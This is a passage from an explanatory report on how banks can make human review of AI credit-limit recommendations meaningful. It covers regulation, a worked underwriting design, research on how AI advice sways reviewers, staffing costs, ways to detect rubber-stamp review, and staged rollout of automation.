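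California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which will limit the rules' effect on card issuers. The rules are still the clearest official description of the difference between reviewing a decision and simply approving it.

### A reviewer who approves 99% of outputs in seconds

Suppose a bank employs someone to approve every limit its model suggests. The reviewer spends ten seconds on each case, gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and changes 1% of them, or about 29. How much this person counts for depends on the rule:

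| Rule | What it asks for | Would this reviewer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The actual reasons for a refusal or covered limit cut | The rule requires no reviewer, and the reasons would nearly always be the model's |
| OCC framework (non-binding) | Human control suited to the consequences | Perhaps, on a literal reading of "review and approval" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence, or safeguards for an automated decision | Almost certainly not |
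| EU consumer credit directive | An explanation and a review when the customer asks | No, because the customer could still request both |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competent people able to oversee and overrule the system | Doubtful |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards for an automated decision | Almost certainly not |
| California, from January 2027 | Understanding, analysis and authority | No, because ten seconds leaves no time for analysis |

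According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework, a monitor needs the practical ability to intervene, but an approver only has to review and approve. An examiner could insist that ten seconds is too short to count as a review, and the framework's discussion of volume would support that. A bank could equally point out that the framework imposes no requirements.

The reviewer's 99% agreement rate is weaker evidence against them than their ten-second reviews. A perfect reviewer would also agree 99% of the time with a model that is wrong in 1% of cases. European data protection authorities, in guidelines that predate the Schufa judgment, ask for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An excellent underwriter might approve an obviously safe customer in ten seconds, but nobody can consider a thin credit file,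 a gap in income and a letter explaining the gap in that time.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show how often the reviewer upholds the model's refusals. Suppose the model refuses 5,900 of 10,000 applicants, and all 100 of the reviewer's changes turn refusals into approvals. Then 98.3% of the refusals still stand, which is close to the "almost all cases" in the Schufa judgment. A reviewer who agreed with 80% of refusals after reading each file would be in a much stronger position, though no court has said that 80% is low enough.

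A decision that fails the European test can still be lawful, because the bank can often justify automation as necessary for the contract if it provides the safeguards. But a bank that believes its reviewer takes it outside Article 22 may not have set up those safeguards or told customers about them. It would then be paying for 2,880 reviews a day and still breaking the law, while a competitor that openly automated its decisions and offered a proper appeal could comply with a much smaller staff.

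## How an advisory algorithm could work in practice

If a bank wants its underwriters to do more than approve limits in ten seconds, it has to choose what they see, in what order, and how far they can depart from the model. In one workable design, the underwriter commits to a limit before seeing the model's, can ask for missing facts, and refers large disagreements with the model to a second person. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these choices, but most involved medical images, company reports or games, so a bank would still have to test the design on its own cases.

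### One application

A hypothetical applicant earns $52,000, has two accounts on file, and had no income for six months of last year. The model estimates a 6% chance of default, just above the break-even point in the earlier profit formula, and recommends refusal.

Before seeing this, the underwriter reviews the application and credit file on a first screen that leaves out the applicant's name. There, the underwriter has to enter a provisional limit and any missing fact that could change it. The underwriter enters $2,000 and asks about the gap in income.

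With this first figure on record, the bank can measure how strongly the model's advice pulls the underwriter. Researchers call the measure the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) / (advice − first figure)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it in full. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images with and without AI advice. The average weight was 0.51, and the advice had more influence under time pressure. An underwriter who gave advice the same weight would lower their limit from $2,000 to about $1,000 after seeing the recommended refusal, despite learning nothing new about the applicant. Committing to a figure before seeing the recommendation doesn't prevent this change, but it makes the change visible. No published experiment from these two years appears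 to have compared setting credit limits before and after seeing a recommendation.

Underwriters should also request missing facts before they see the model's output. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points, and higher stakes made no clear difference. An underwriter who has already seen "refuse" may stop thinking about which facts are missing.

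A colleague who doesn't set limits now phones the applicant and asks questions from a short permitted list, such as why income stopped and whether the applicant has paid off a listed debt. The applicant was on parental leave but has returned to the same job, and sends two pay stubs. The colleague records only "on leave, returned to same employer", because the type of leave has no bearing on repayment and could be used to guess the applicant's sex.

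Such a call also helps the bank show that a person did more than repeat the model's work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator asks assessors in its 2025 guidance to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. In the earlier example, people who had returned to work had a 3% chance of default, so the underwriter raises the provisional limit to $2,500.

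No recent experiment shows which questions are worth asking card applicants. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' study of the Chinese small-business lender, which found that soft information added more value when officers overrode a recommended refusal than when they agreed with a recommended approval.

### The range and the reasons

The underwriter sees the model's output, a range of $0 to $500, only at this point. A bank can build such a range by including every limit whose expected profit is close to the maximum.

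*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 1,600 people who played a game about containing wildfires. Players could choose only among actions that an AI scored close to its top-scoring action. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI. The researchers had to experiment to find how wide the set of allowed actions should be, and a bank would have to do the same. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people label images more accurately when they must pick from a set of likely labels.

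Players could not choose an option outside the set. The same rule would be a mistake for this applicant, because the range is based on a 6% estimate that is now known to be wrong from the phone call. The design therefore lets an underwriter choose a limit outside the range based on a new fact.

The screen must also explain the range without discouraging the underwriter from questioning it. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge an algorithm's decisions on hypothetical credit applications. Some saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, while others saw only the data it used, along with the importance of each item and the exact decision rule.

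| What was wrong with the decision | Caught with the full list of data | Caught with the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | 92% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| A relevant fact ignored | 51% | 31% |

People who saw the rule felt more confident about challenging a bad decision but were worse at spotting one. The researchers suggest that people with more detail may check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule made sense. The participants were consumers judging a simplified algorithm, but an underwriter could easily make the same mistake. The screen should therefore list everything the bank knows about the applicant and mark which facts the model used. Here it would show that the model counted the gap in income but had no information about the return to work.

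Written explanations need particular care. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first choice. With a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to the AI's answer 73% of the time, compared with 37% for people with experience. A short list of facts seems safer than a fluent paragraph, at least for new underwriters.

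### Who may override, and by how much

The underwriter still wants to set a $2,500 limit, which is $2,000 above the range. Under the bank's rules, an underwriter can choose any limit within the range, and can go up to $1,000 above it after recording a new fact. Anything higher goes to a second underwriter, who sees the file and the new fact but neither the model's range nor the first underwriter's figure. The second underwriter chooses $2,200. The two figures are within 20% of each other, so the applicant gets $2,500.

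Those dollar amounts are invented, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 shows how large an override a card underwriter should be allowed to make. The slider experiment did not test different caps.

The evidence on how paperwork affects overrides is better. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures. They missed more real errors but also made fewer false corrections, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank whose reviewers rarely override should ask for the same short written reason whether they agree or disagree. If reviewers override too freely, requiring a little extra work for each override may help.

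Tiredness is another reason to limit overrides. Chen and colleagues found that fatigue and complexity hurt officers' results more when they overrode a recommended refusal. A bank could let an underwriter hold such a case until the next morning. It should also make clear that it won't penalize anyone for a well-documented override. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, says reviewers need knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

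### One proposed increase

Another hypothetical customer has a $4,000 limit, owes $2,000, has never missed a payment and hasn't asked for more credit. The model recommends raising the limit by $2,500.

The reviewer again sees the account before the model's recommendation. This time the screen prompts the reviewer to judge both whether the customer is likely to repay and whether a higher limit would help them. It shows that the customer paid $540 in interest over the past year and only $230 toward the debt itself. The reviewer expects repayment but enters "no increase", and keeps that answer after seeing the recommendation.

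The bank lets one reviewer block any credit limit increase the customer didn't request, but requires two to approve a limit higher than the model recommends. A customer whose increase is wrongly blocked can still ask for one, whereas lowering a limit later doesn't erase debt the customer has already taken on. How well this works still depends on how reviewers are instructed and paid, and no experiment has tested it.

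### When the customer disagrees

Two months later, the same customer asks for $1,000 more to cover an apartment deposit. A reviewer refuses, citing the balance and the slow repayment. The customer has just started a second job, which the bank's records don't show.

The refusal notice should list the facts the bank used, the main reasons, and a way to appeal. It should also warn against likely misreadings. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied how people interpret explanations of a model's decision on a higher credit card limit. In interviews, the nine participants often filled gaps in an explanation with plausible guesses. For example, they thought a chart of how the prediction changed with one fact showed how important that fact was. More explanations did not reliably correct them. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot helped people recognize unsupported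 conclusions by pointing out what an explanation could not show, then supplying one that answered the question. A notice that gives a high balance as a reason for refusal could therefore add that paying off the balance would not guarantee a higher limit.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on decisions that nobody reviewed beforehand, offers a good standard for any appeal. The person handling the appeal should have the original data, consider any new evidence, and be able to change the result. The company must act within one month, or up to two more months for complex requests. Spot checks by the company don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the customer must be able to start the review.

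In this design, the appeal goes to someone who took no part in the refusal and can raise a limit by up to $2,000 without further approval. The handler sees the customer's new pay stub, works out that the extra income covers the payments, and approves a $1,000 increase. If the handler had lacked that authority, the customer would have been in much the same position as the people who called about their Apple Cards.

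The ICO also recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions on appeal. If reviewers overturn 40% of refusals when the customer mentions a new job, the bank probably has outdated income data and should also fix it for customers who never appealed. No recent experiment has measured whether such appeals improve card limits.

### Four jobs for the model

The design so far combines several uses of a model that a bank could also adopt separately.

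| Role | How it works | Failure it guards against | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The underwriter chooses a limit, then sees the model's and may revise | Copying the model | Clinging to a poor first judgment |
| Disagreement check | The underwriter and the model work separately, and a second person settles differences | One person's mistake or favoritism | Approving a mistake that the underwriter and the model share |
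| Permitted range | The underwriter chooses between a minimum and a maximum | Extreme limits | Excluding the right limit when the model lacks a fact |
| Sorter | The model selects the cases that people review | Spending reviewers' attention on easy cases | Confident errors that nobody sees |

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a disagreement check, using over 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The check was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own view only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the correct AI 71% of the time.

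The check did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. In those disagreements, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so the check did better on average. If the average gains and losses stayed the same, the check would do better as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

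Beating ordinary advice is easier than beating the model alone. If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the check is:

Accuracy = h × m + h² × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × m × h

Here h is the share of cases a person gets right and m is the share the model gets right. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. If the model is right 80% of the time and people 70%, the check is right 82.6% of the time. If people are right only 60% of the time, that falls to 74.4%, below the model's accuracy. People need to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the check to beat this model. Given how the auto underwriters performed, it is far from certain that people in card lending would be.

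The researchers calculated these results by pairing judgments people had already made, so no organization had run the check. They also studied choices between categories, whereas a credit limit is an amount, so a bank would have to decide how close two limits must be to count as agreement, such as within 20%. In the ten datasets, the second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases, which would make the check expensive to use for every limit.

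### The staffing sum

An issuer with 10 million cards that raises the limit on 12% of them each year makes 1.2 million such decisions. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes 200,000 hours, which is a year's work for 125 reviewers at 1,600 hours each. At $40 an hour, the reviews cost $8 million, or $6.67 per decision. A disagreement check at the rates above would need about 28 to 61 more reviewers.

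The review would cost about 21% of the $31.50 profit that an average $2,500 increase earns in its first year at a 4% chance of default. It would cost more than the roughly $6.30 that a $500 increase earns in a year. A half-hour interview like those in China would raise the cost to $20 per decision and the number of staff to 375.

Referring only 5% of the decisions would take six or seven reviewers and cost $400,000, saving $7.6 million. The number of errors the bank would miss depends on how well it chooses the cases to refer. The table uses the earlier assumptions that the model gets 2% of cases wrong, and that reviewers correct half the errors they see but wrongly change 3% of sound decisions.

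| Decisions reviewed | Yearly cost | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 0 | 24,000 |
| All | $8 million | 12,000 | 35,280 | 47,280 |
| 5%, containing half of all errors | $400,000 | 6,000 | 1,440 | 19,440 |
| 5%, chosen at random | $400,000 | 600 | 1,764 | 25,164 |

Well-chosen referrals produce the fewest wrong decisions, even though they leave 12,000 errors that no reviewer sees. They can also save the bank more than they cost. Suppose each error is a $2,500 increase for someone with a 10% chance of default, which costs the bank an expected $90 a year. The 6,000 corrections save $540,000, which leaves the bank about $95,000 ahead after subtracting the reviewers' cost and the profit lost when they wrongly change sound decisions. Full review would lose money unless each correction saved at least $667, even if reviewers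 never changed a sound decision.

This calculation counts only the bank's losses. The customer who paid $540 in interest would not count as an error, and a rule that refers uncertain predictions of default to reviewers might never select them. The bank could refer such customers under a separate rule, or stop offering them unrequested increases, which would need no reviewers.

### Signs that review has become a formality

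A bank can believe that its staff make credit limit decisions when they only approve the model's. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their hiring tools only supported decisions, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement.

Override rates are the easiest sign to monitor, if the bank assigns cases to reviewers at random. If the average rate is 4%, a reviewer who handles 960 cases a month should make about 38 overrides, and random variation will usually leave the number between 26 and 51. A reviewer who makes only five deserves a closer look, since they may be careless or may be right that the model seldom needs correcting. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely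 agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

The bank should calculate the rates separately for approvals and refusals, and for different groups of customers. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from hiring in which managers consider a successful candidate's answers and profile but reject another with a click because of a low score.

Time per case is less informative. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences, though, people who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better. A bank can use time to catch impossibly quick reviews, but it shouldn't use it to rank reviewers.

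Planted errors are a more direct test. The bank mixes invented files with known mistakes into the ordinary work and counts how many each reviewer catches. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules, so a test full of typing errors would overstate how well reviewers do. The bank should also plant harder errors, such as a low limit based on a debt that the customer has since repaid. With 50 planted files per reviewer each quarter, under 2% of the workload, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

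In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence about how a bank's reviewers would respond to a larger bonus for catching errors. Participants who were skeptical of AI made fewer mistakes, so a bank might benefit from having a few skeptics on its review team.

To find out whether review improves lending, which none of these measures shows, the bank has to choose cases at random for review and later compare their results with those of cases the model decided alone. It would need about 23,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 4% to 3.5%. Reviewing one group would cost about $153,000, which a large issuer could afford but a small one could not.

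A bank needs a different trial to test whether the model's advice helps reviewers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomize individual cases from those that randomize people. If the same underwriter sees advice on only some cases, what they learn from it may influence their decisions on the others. Assigning whole teams to work with or without advice avoids much of this problem. In a "stepped wedge" trial, teams start using the advice at different, randomly chosen dates, which suits a bank that plans to give it to everyone eventually.

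### From shadow run to bounded automation

A new model should first go through a shadow run, scoring real cases without affecting any customer. It can then advise underwriters, and later take over a limited set of decisions. The OCC's November framework supports this caution but does not require it. According to Morrison Foerster, before deployment a bank may document what a system can do and which circumstances call for human review or suspension, and it may require approval at important stages.

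| Stage | What the model does | Conditions for moving forward | Conditions for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Scores real cases without affecting customers | Defaults match the forecasts, and the model passes its bias tests | The bank corrects the model and repeats the run |
| Advice | Shows underwriters a range after they enter their own limit | Results are at least as good as before, and reviewers catch most planted errors | Missed payments exceed the forecast, or reviewers start approving everything |
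| Bounded automation | Raises limits alone, within set bounds | Random review shows no benefit from human judgment in the next group of cases | Losses, complaints or successful appeals pass a threshold set in advance |

If the model forecasts a 4% default rate for 20,000 customers in the shadow run, about 800 should default. Between roughly 745 and 855 defaults would fit the forecast, though a recession could push many customers into default at once and make the error much larger. The run has to last long enough for defaults to appear. It also can't show how customers would have used limits they never received, so the advice stage should begin with small changes to limits.

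Under bounded automation, the bank might let the model raise limits by up to $1,000 for customers who have agreed to the increase and pay off more debt each year than they pay in interest. The bank should still send a random 1% of decisions to reviewers. For the issuer with 10 million cards, that is 12,000 cases a year, at a cost of about $80,000. These reviews keep some reviewers in practice and produce a steady supply of comparisons. No experiment has tested this sequence in card lending, so the thresholds are a matter of judgment.

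Moving back is harder than it looks in the table, because a bank with six or seven reviewers can't suddenly give them a failed model's work. It can pause limit increases, and delaying 100,000 of them by a month would cost only about $260,000 in expected profit. New applicants can't wait as easily, so the bank should also keep an older, well-tested scorecard ready to set small first limits.
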